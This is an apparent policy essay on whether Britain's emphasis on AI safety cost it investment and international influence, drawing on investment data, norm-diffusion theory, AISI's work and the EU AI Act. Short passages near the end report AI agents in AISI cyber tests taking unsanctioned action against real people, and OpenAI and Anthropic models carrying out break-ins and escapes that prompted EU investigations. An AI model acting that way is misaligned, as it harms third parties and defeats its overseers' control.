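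These effects are large, and they are serious evidence that rules can harm young companies. But they probably exaggerate the loss to Europe. If an investor moved money from Berlin to Boston because of GDPR, the European figure would fall and the American one would rise, so the gap between them would count the same money twice. The study also covers only the first months of the law, when companies were still working out what it meant.

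The GDPR study's relevance to British AI depends mainly on which law Britain passes. GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, even one with three employees. A bill for a handful of frontier developers would apply to almost no start-ups, so there is little reason to expect a similar fall. A broader law would be more like GDPR, which would make the study's warning much more relevant. The study provides very little evidence about voluntary testing, which is all that Britain has now.

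The Porter hypothesis, by contrast, holds that strict, well-designed environmental rules can make companies more competitive by pushing them to find improvements they had overlooked. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, proposed it in 1991. Economists distinguish a weak version, in which rules lead to more innovation, from a strong one, in which the innovation more than pays for complying. Lanoie and colleagues (2011) tested both in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, using a survey of about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries. They found that stricter policy went with more environmental research, which supports the weak version, but that the gains from this research did not outweigh the cost of the rules, as the strong version predicts they would.

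Even the weak version would help Britain less than it helps a country that regulates its own factories, because a British rule on frontier models would mainly push American companies to innovate, and they could do that in California. Britain would gain if British firms sold those companies testing services, a business known as AI assurance.

Lord Holmes prefers the example of the "regulatory sandbox" that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016, in which new firms try out products on real customers under the regulator's supervision. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020) finds that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining than similar firms that had not. It suggests that investors learned more about a firm when a regulator had looked at it closely.

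This evidence is at least British, and it shows that regulators can attract investment as well as discourage it. It supports the sandboxes in the Regulating for Growth Bill more than compulsory safety tests, because firms apply to join a sandbox and get help and some flexibility. AISI's testing is also voluntary, but the companies it tests have no trouble raising money.

### Whether investors stayed away

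If the safety emphasis had badly hurt British AI, the damage should be visible from 2024, the first full year after the Bletchley summit. The law firm Burges Salmon sets out the official figures for the years before and after the summit.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50,040 | 64,539 | 86,139 |
| Revenue | £10.6bn | £14.2bn | £23.9bn |
| Value added to the economy | £3.7bn | £5.8bn | £11.8bn |
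| Companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |

Revenue rose by 34% in 2023 and 68% in 2024, and the number of jobs rose by 29% and then 33%. The figures include diversified companies, for which AI is only one line of business, so part of the increase probably came from established firms taking up AI. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) attributes the growth to AI's spread through industries such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing. That spread would have happened without AISI, and it also happened in other countries.

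Investment is a more direct test of reputation. British AI companies raised £2.9 billion in 2024, which the UK government called a record. In 2025 they raised £6.3 billion in 917 deals, according to London Loves Business' *Britain's AI investment boom is creating winners* (2026). Tech Nation counted over $11 billion of venture capital for AI in the first half of 2026, in a report published on 10 June, before the half-year ended. The report ranks Britain third in the world as an AI market, according to IT Brief UK's *UK tech sector valued at GBP £1.6 trillion, report finds* (2026).

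Almost half of the 2025 total went to two companies: Nscale, which builds data centres and other AI infrastructure and raised £2.5 billion, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The rest of British AI raised a little over £3.1 billion, perhaps a tenth more than the whole sector raised in 2024, though a fair comparison would also exclude the biggest deals from the 2024 figure. Investors were clearly willing to put money into Britain, but the boom was much narrower than the 2025 total suggests.

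Investment had already reached a record in 2024, while AISI still had its old name and ministers were still promising binding rules. It doubled after the government shifted its emphasis towards growth in early 2025, with its growth plan and AISI's new name, and critics might also credit that shift for the increase. These figures can't rule that out, but building data centres was profitable worldwide in 2025, which seems a likelier reason for Nscale's success than AISI's new name.

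Small firms told Lord Ranger that talk of safety drowned out their successes, and they may well be right. They have had a harder time than the headline figures suggest, and a founder who can't get a journalist's attention may struggle to get an investor's. But in the government's survey, 61% of AI businesses named access to equity investment as a significant obstacle. The Startup Coalition's proposals concern tax, visas, computing and the shares universities take in new companies, and don't include toning down the public discussion of safety.

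### Electricity, computing and capital

Electricity is probably the clearest rival explanation. Cavanaugh and Singer report that British industrial power costs three times as much as American power, and that the government admits some data centres face a 15-year wait for a grid connection. They add that 80% of the country's working data centre capacity is in London, where space and power are scarce.

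A medium-sized data centre by current standards, drawing 100 megawatts all year, uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If electricity cost 6p per kilowatt-hour in America and 18p in Britain, to take illustrative prices, the data centre would pay about £105 million a year more in Britain. That is more than AISI spends in a year, even with the extra money from the 2026 Budget. A 15-year wait is worse, because several generations of chips would become obsolete before the data centre had power.

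As a result, Britain has little computing capacity. An independent review for the government in 2023 put Britain's share of the world's supercomputing capacity at 1.3%, and found that the country had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth in 2022. Most of that decline happened before anyone in government was discussing frontier AI. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the specialised AI training machines in its data, and China 15%. It described Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal. The British government now plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold.

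Capital is scarce for British AI companies trying to grow to full size. Burges Salmon describes the industry as strong in the early stages of company formation, and almost half of the deals in 2025 went to companies raising outside money for the first time. Rounds of £100 million or more made up about 60% of the money raised that year, but few companies got one. Meanwhile, equity investment in smaller British businesses of all kinds fell by 4% to £12.3 billion, although AI's share of it rose.

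The Startup Coalition blames several policies. Universities took an average stake of 16.1% in the start-ups that came out of their research in 2024, down from 25% a decade earlier, but the Coalition thinks this still puts off founders and investors. Britain also taxes profits that a company reinvests, whereas Estonia taxes profits only when the company pays them out. CoreWeave, a sponsor of the Coalition's report, rents out computing for AI. This may explain some of the Coalition's interest in computing, though CoreWeave has no obvious interest in how universities divide up shares.

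Promising British companies that can't raise enough money at home often sell to foreign buyers. Google bought DeepMind. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm for £24 billion in 2016, and in 2024 it bought Graphcore, a Bristol company that had tried to compete with Nvidia in AI chips. DeepMind and Arm were probably the two companies that could have given Britain the most bargaining power, and both were sold years before it set up a safety institute.

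The home market is also small for a company that needs to spread the cost of an expensive model over many customers. Britain has about 70 million people, while the United States has around 340 million. The government is a large customer that could make up some of the difference, but techUK says the design of public contracts persistently keeps smaller firms out.

### Countries of similar size

France is the natural comparison because it has nearly the same population as Britain and a slightly smaller economy. Britain has no independent developer of general-purpose models with the standing of France's Mistral. Critics of the safety emphasis can also point to investment trends around the Bletchley summit. According to Stanford, which uses a different definition of AI companies from the British government's, private AI investment in Britain rose by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024, from $3.8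 billion to $4.5 billion. It rose by more than half in France, from $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion, and by about 60% in the United States.

That is the best evidence for the second premise, but it is weak. One large fundraising by Mistral in June 2024 accounts for more than half of the French increase, and Britain still attracted much more than France in total. (China, with $9.3 billion, was only about twice as far up as Britain, though private investment leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends.)

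It is also hard to call France less cautious. Its government did talk more about opportunity, and in 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. But it lost part of that argument, so Mistral has to comply with a binding AI law that applies to British developers only if they sell in the EU. Unlike Britain, France has a state that invests alongside private backers on a large scale, which the Startup Coalition envies, and nuclear power stations that produce about two-thirds of its electricity.

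Germany took the same side as France in 2023 and attracted less than half as much AI investment as Britain in 2024. Japan chose a light approach, passing an AI law in 2025 that has no penalties, and it also attracted far less private investment than Britain in 2024. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, and each differs from Britain in many other ways. But it is hard to find a country of similar size that talked less about risk and built a stronger AI industry as a result.

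## How countries shape international AI norms

The third premise is that a country without a strong AI industry cannot shape international norms. Whether that is true depends on how norms spread. A country with a large market can set rules that foreign companies follow everywhere because they want to keep selling there. Experts can develop methods that people in other countries adopt because the methods work. Governments can also persuade each other, often by holding a summit where those attending sign a joint statement. Britain has relied on expertise and persuasion, while the European Union relies mostly on its market.

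### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the influence of large markets its usual name. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its rules without needing treaties or other countries' cooperation. If a company has to change a product to sell it to Europeans, it will sometimes sell the changed product everywhere, since one version costs less to make than two. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for this to happen:

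1. The market is so large and rich that companies can't afford to leave it.
2. The government has the staff, expertise and powers to write and enforce rules.
3. It wants strict rules. A company that obeys the strictest rules can usually sell in laxer countries too.
4. The rules cover something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere.
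5. Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for that market.

When companies change their behaviour worldwide for these reasons, Bradford calls it a "de facto" Brussels effect. A "de jure" effect follows when other governments pass similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them. None of the conditions requires a country to have its own companies in the industry it regulates.

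In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. They tentatively expected both effects for parts of the law. They considered this likely for medical devices, because multinational firms sell much the same product in many countries, and less likely for credit scoring, because its markets are more regional. They also thought a rule would spread more easily if it affected a choice made early in development, since a company would then have to build two products in parallel to avoid applying it everywhere.

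By the same reasoning, European rules about how developers assess and secure frontier models should spread further than rules about what users see. Developers are unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe, and they only need to assess a model's dangers once. But they can easily switch on a filter in one region or release a product there six months late.

Britain meets some of Bradford's conditions, but not the most important one.

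| Condition | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | About 450 million people | About 70 million people |
| Capacity to regulate | An AI Office with legal powers over developers | AISI's testers, who have no such powers |
| Strict rules | The AI Act | No law on frontier developers |
| Customers who stay put | Yes | Yes |
| One version for every market | Likely for training, less so for filters and release dates | The same |

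Parliament could pass a law giving AISI powers, but the British market would still be about a sixth the size of the EU's. A developer that left Britain to avoid a rule would therefore lose far fewer customers than one that left the EU.

Some people think this kind of influence is illegitimate. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticises the EU for using access to its market to impose rules on people who had no say in them and whose countries may have different needs. The paper questions whether the Brussels effect is fair, and assumes that it is strong.

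### Norm entrepreneurs and the tipping point

Governments also adopt norms when no market forces them to. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a norm spreads. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how others ought to behave, persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and others adopt it quickly, partly to look respectable. Eventually people take it for granted and stop arguing about it.

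Norm entrepreneurs don't need to come from a powerful country. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to let women vote, ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States. But norms can take a long time to spread, and many never do. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then reached about 48 more in the next twenty years. Many of the same campaigners also tried to restrict alcohol but failed.

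Finnemore and Sikkink think that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support. Britain and France were critical to the 1997 ban on land mines because they made land mines. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

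American and Chinese companies build almost all frontier models, so the United States and China are the critical states for AI. Commercial strength therefore matters less for the country doing the persuading than for the countries it has to persuade. This counts against the strict version of the third premise, but Britain's task is still not easy. Britain's own support counted for a lot on land mines because the British could stop making them, but it counts for less on frontier AI because British companies build few of the models.

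The theory also holds that norms spread more easily from countries that others see as successful and want to imitate. This supports critics of the safety emphasis, since a country with a failing technology industry might find fewer imitators. Norms also spread more easily, according to the theory, when they concern physical harm to innocent people with an obvious cause. The worst harms feared from AI haven't happened yet, and people disagree about how they would. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis.

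Expertise can help with persuasion. Finnemore and Sikkink mention a study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with other ecologists. These recruits then promoted the same norms from inside. Britain has tried something similar with AI institutes. This approach requires skilled people more than an AI industry, although testers also need someone to give them access to frontier models.

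### Bletchley and China

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it was the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The 28 countries make up about 15% of the members of the United Nations. If the EU's signature counts for all its member states, the share is about a quarter, still short of a third. But Britain, which had no frontier company of its own, got both critical states to sign.

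Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes the Bletchley Declaration as a political commitment to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. A government could keep that commitment without asking developers to do anything. The summit affected developers through a separate understanding that governments would test new models, and AISI's access to models still depends on it.

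China's participation also proved hard to repeat. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not sign the governments' declaration six months later at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea. Britain itself refused to sign at the third summit, in Paris. China's presence at Bletchley shows that a middle power can bring rivals together, but it is much weaker evidence that their cooperation will last.

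### What the companies promised at Seoul

At Seoul, British diplomacy engaged AI developers more directly. Sixteen companies made commitments there, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more joined later. The companies promised that, before the Paris summit in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks explaining how they would judge and manage severe risks. The strongest promise, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

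The first AI safety framework dates to September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so Britain did not invent them. The Seoul commitments drew on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. But the Seoul summit does seem to have led other companies to write their own. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a published framework in September 2024. METR later counted twelve, with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among the additions. Some of them might have published one anyway, but the timing suggests that the Seoul deadline influenced them.

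Eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework in late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories and, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the French company Mistral. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, graded the original sixteen signatories on whether they had kept their word. None scored above a B-, and six got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

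AI companies' published safety frameworks contain weaker commitments than one might expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could clearly have done better. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether the company has kept its word. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

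*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. The Seoul summit changed what several large companies put in writing, but there is much less evidence that it changed which models they trained or released.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain also proposed at Bletchley that scientists write a shared account of what they know about AI's risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chaired the work, and AISI coordinated an interim version in May 2024. About 100 experts contributed to the first full report in 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members to an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. Rachovitsa considers the report the first comprehensive and authoritative shared account of the subject.

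Britain's influence through the International AI Safety Report needed almost no commercial strength. Britain supplied staff and money, and scientists from rival countries accepted its invitation to take part. The report covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, giving governments a common vocabulary even when they disagree about policy.

The report makes no recommendations to developers and can affect them only through governments that use it. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cites research on developers' safety frameworks and on whether developers kept earlier promises to the White House. That research could be useful evidence for a government that wanted to replace voluntary promises with law. Bengio also sits on a scientific panel that advises the EU, and his advice there can lead it to legally require a developer to provide information.

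### Inspect and the people who use it

In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. Researchers can use it to set a model a series of tasks, score the results, record what the model did and repeat the test on another model. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* said the release would allow a consistent approach to safety testing around the world.

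Many professional testers of frontier models have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had run tens of thousands of tests with its own software before it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. Its *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that building the same tools separately was wasteful, and that converting tests into a partner's format had been "quite painful". AISI says that METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and that the software has more than 240 contributors and over 200 ready-made tests. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* lists the American government's institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among the users of that collection of tests.

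This resembles the Brussels effect. Testers save money by sharing one system, just as a manufacturer saves money by making one product, so each new user gives others a reason to join. But nobody needs access to the British market to benefit, and this influence costs very little. The organisation that maintains the collection of ready-made tests asked donors for $50,000 to keep it going while it looked for long-term funding.

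Besides Inspect, Britain has exported a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, helped create the method, and the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the first international treaty on AI, adopted it.

A developer could run every test in the collection, get alarming scores and release the model anyway, because adopting a test doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. The best evidence that British expertise changes developers' conduct comes from AISI's own testing. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons risks uncovered dozens of weaknesses and led to fixes. Beaumont is AISI's director, so he has an interest in reporting success, but it would be hard to explain why these companies work with AISI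 if its findings were useless to them.

These repairs are worthwhile, but AISI still finds gaps in every model. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, objected that the British and American institutes used different methods.

Influence that comes from expertise also depends on a good reputation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. Microsoft is a partner of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and risks little by praising a body that can't regulate it. That autumn AISI also had to explain a mistake. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report and changed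 its security.

### Institutes on the British model

Several governments have copied AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help, though Rachovitsa thinks only Britain's is well resourced. In May 2026, according to The Indian Express, the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that were similar in some ways to AISI's approach. If Washington adopted such rules, British expertise would affect developers' conduct through American law, but developers would have less reason to care about AISI's views.

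An international network of AI safety institutes has existed since 2024. Its members are nine countries and the EU; China is not a member. The members have tested models together, although the United States missed the second and third exercises. Britain and the United States wanted to rename the network, but the other members at first refused. In December 2025 the members agreed to call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which removed the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

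The network completed its first guidance in July 2026. The guidance advises independent testers on how to choose tests, compare results fairly and find out what a model can do at its best. The Australian government published it for Australian testers in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The network agreed on this norm under British coordination.

But Britain didn't decide the content of the guidance alone. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guidance builds on earlier publications, most notably one from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which CAISI belongs. NIST (2026) said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. The United States has influenced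 the network's methods even though CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has little frontier industry beyond Mistral, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The largest fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

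The first serious test of these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. The Commission asked both companies for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

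Britain can't demand such answers, although AISI may well understand the models better than the Commission's staff do. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to them anyway if they sell in Europe.

The EU's influence also has limits. The Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that a company is still testing. A Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. AISI, by contrast, can find problems before a model is released, if the developer gives it access. The Commission has also not yet fined anyone under these powers,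 and President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. If American pressure made the Commission back down, a large market would seem a much less reliable source of influence.

Even so, the EU is strong evidence against the idea that only countries with frontier companies can shape norms. Its advantage in customers got American developers to accept duties that no European competitor was powerful enough to impose on them. Critics could therefore revise the third premise to say that a country needs either companies or customers to get binding rules obeyed. Having frontier companies also lets the US government put pressure on developers directly, including over which foreign testers see their models.

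Spending public money to create a British frontier company would give ministers a company to regulate, but it wouldn't make OpenAI need British customers any more than it does now. Even with 450 million people, the EU would have little influence if it had no rules or nobody able to enforce them.

### How a promise became a legal duty

The safety framework is the clearest case of a norm shaped by expertise, persuasion and market power together. A few American developers had already begun to write these documents when developers at the Seoul summit publicly promised to do so by a deadline. AISI then held a conference on frameworks, and three of its researchers, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, described how to write a good one in *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*. In 2024, 17 Chinese developers made similar promises, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

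The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to give the AI Office a safety framework. California also requires frameworks and can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect these requirements to help the norm spread, because laws make it clearer what a norm requires and who will punish violations.

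Britain deserves some of the credit for the spread of AI safety frameworks, but it is hard to say how much. Developers started the practice of publishing them, and the EU and California might have required something similar without the Seoul summit. The summit probably made the regulators' job easier, because a dozen companies had already published frameworks by the time the rules were written, so the companies could hardly argue that doing so was impractical.

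Britain, too, could have made developers' promise to follow their own safety frameworks legally binding, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to do so in 2024. Britain would have had less power than the EU to make a reluctant developer comply, but more than it has now. If OpenAI broke its own framework, California could fine it and the European Commission could investigate, but the British government could only ask for an explanation.

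## What Britain gained by moving towards growth and security in 2025

In 2025 the Labour government took some of the advice of those who had criticised Britain's emphasis on AI safety. It adopted a plan for growth, refused to sign an international declaration on AI, removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute and signed a technology agreement with the United States. If the emphasis on safety had been holding Britain back, these changes should have brought investment or influence that it would not otherwise have had.

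### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of the 2024 election, Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write a new AI strategy. The resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* appeared on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, all of which the UK government (2025) accepted the same day. The government promised to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning permission faster. Clifford also wanted to recruit leading researchers from abroad and make copyright law at least as favourable to AI developers as the EU's.

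In his most ambitious chapter, on British companies, Clifford wrote that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier. He doubted that private investors alone would fund a new challenger to the leading firms, and he wanted the state to be as active as the governments of Japan and Singapore had been in the 1960s. Part of his reasoning was that the people and countries that decide how AI systems work, including how safe they are, would have great power over everyone else's lives. The Lords committee had made a similar argument a year earlier.

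But Clifford also recommended expanding AISI, whose success he called "a significant and growing source of international influence". He wanted the government to say quickly how it would regulate frontier models, which it still had not done by December 2026. He proposed a government team to headhunt AI researchers. The first-year update to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) credits that team with taking AISI past 100 technical staff, so the growth plan helped the safety institute hire.

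### The Paris summit and the new name

Vance made the critics' argument most bluntly at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He put "AI opportunity" ahead of "AI safety", which he called the subject of an earlier summit (The Washington Times, 2025). He said the future would be won "by building", from power plants to chip factories. Britain was poorly placed to meet that standard because it has expensive electricity and makes hardly any advanced chips.

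Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national safety. Taken at face value, this was a complaint that the declaration was too weak on risk, nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. But ministers were also delaying their AI bill that month to stay close to the Trump administration, so they may have refused partly to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

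Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had set it up to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, but it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as one that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether open or closed. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in DSIT's announcement that it had concentrated on security from the start, which would mean the new name mostly described what the staff were already doing.

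### The sums announced

The government's figures suggest that the pace of investment pledges rose by roughly a third after the growth plan began. The infographic for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) puts the investment pledged between January 2025 and January 2026 at £68 billion, or £5.7 billion a month. Companies were already announcing British data centres before the plan existed. In its response to Clifford, the UK government (2025) counted more than £25 billion of private investment in new data centres since July 2024, or about £4 billion a month. The comparison assumes that the government counted both totals in the same way, and the rise came during a worldwide boom in building data centres.

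Ministers also linked £14 billion of private commitments to the plan on the day they published it. Some of the companies may have known what was coming, but they can't have planned projects of that size in response to a document published that day.

Public AI computing capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Much of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at Bristol University that began operating in July 2025. Sunak's government had announced it in 2023, when critics thought safety was distracting ministers from other priorities.

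### The American technology deal

Trump visited Britain in September 2025, and on the 18th the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* lists joint research, exports of chips and models, and closer work between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, including staff exchanges. But the memorandum isn't legally binding and commits neither government to spend anything. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement.

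The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), thought that Britain and the United States wanted to set common standards that would help them stay ahead of China. If so, Britain might have gained some influence over international norms by working with a much stronger partner, though it would have had to want roughly the same norms.

The headline sums announced around Trump's visit and for the growth zone in North East England are much larger than the new investment they include.

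| Announcement | Headline sum | What the sum includes |
|---|---|---|
| American investment in Britain | £150bn | £90bn from Blackstone over ten years; £31bn from technology companies |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2028 | £22bn | £11bn for existing operations; £11bn for new capital projects |
| Google, over two years | £5bn | Expansion of an existing data centre in Hertfordshire |
| North East growth zone | £30bn | £20bn without a committed investor |

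Blackstone's £90 billion is the largest and vaguest item. The company had already said in June that it would invest about £370 billion across Europe over ten years, and it was unclear how it would spend the British share, according to Reporter.gr's *Τραμπ και Στάρμερ υπέγραψαν «ιστορική» συμφωνία τεχνολογικής συνεργασίας*. The £31 billion from technology companies, which Crowell & Moring's *A Special Relationship Reboot?* (2025) describes, is a better guide to what the visit meant for AI, although it includes Microsoft's ordinary running costs.

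Microsoft's investment is still the best evidence that the turn to growth attracted money. Its £11 billion of capital spending comes to £2.75 billion a year, more than three times the yearly rate it promised for British data centres in 2023, although the two plans overlap in time. In The Construction Index's *Microsoft plans UK data centre drive*, Brad Smith credited the government's work on planning, electricity and a stable regulatory environment. He added that people need confidence that companies are developing AI responsibly. Executives usually praise host governments when they announce investments, but none of the reasons he gave required Britain to give safety less priority.

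After a Guardian investigation, the technology department explained that the £20 billion for the North East was an estimate of the cost of finishing a site and running a data centre there. No company had promised the money. The other £10 billion matches the amount Blackstone had promised in 2024 for a data centre in the same region. If it is the same money, the £30 billion included no new commitments.

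The United States suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal in December 2025, three months after signing it. British officials said the Americans wanted concessions on trade outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reports that British rules on food and industrial goods frustrated American officials. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* lists two more sources of frustration, the Online Safety Act and Britain's tax on large technology companies, which raises about £800 million a year.

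Washington's reported complaints did not include AISI or the testing of frontier models. The Online Safety Act is a safety law, but it concerns harmful content on websites and apps. Britain had delayed its AI bill and renamed its institute without changing the policies that annoyed the Americans most, so these steps unsurprisingly failed to protect the deal.

### What companies have built

Stargate UK was the best-known AI project of the state visit. OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale planned to install 8,000 AI chips in North East England, and perhaps 31,000 eventually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project seven months later, partly because of energy costs and copyright. Another reason was that it was cutting back its spending plans before a stock-market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate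 UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

The project may never have been very firm. The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Nvidia was the only one of the three partners to go there, in February 2026. Arab48's *شكوك تحيط باستثمارات "أوبن إيه آي" المعلنة في مشروع "ستارغيت"* (2026) reports that sources told the newspaper the government had approached OpenAI and Nscale because it wanted a big announcement for Trump's visit. An announcement that a government asks for is weak evidence that its policies have made the country more attractive to investors.

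Other projects have had trouble too. Nscale's site at Loughton in Essex, which was supposed to house Britain's largest AI supercomputer, won't have enough grid power until the early 2030s, according to *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026). A £15 billion scheme by the start-up AI Pathfinder collapsed after the company had raised over £100 million, *Michael Dell, Lord Johnson and the 'gun to the head' meeting* (Hunt, 2026) reported in July.

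Some building is going ahead. In August 2026 the developer DataVita secured £300 million to expand one data centre and build another in the Lanarkshire growth zone, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*. A state-owned fund guaranteed two-thirds of the money, so taxpayers carry much of the risk. The North East zone is due to have more than 400 megawatts of power in 2028.

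In City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid 'phantom funding' scrutiny*, Narayan said the government's £68 billion figure described projects at different stages, and that nobody was claiming £68 billion of data centres were already running. He pointed to working data centres in Lancashire and construction in the North East. This is a reasonable description of a pipeline, but some projects in a pipeline are never finished.

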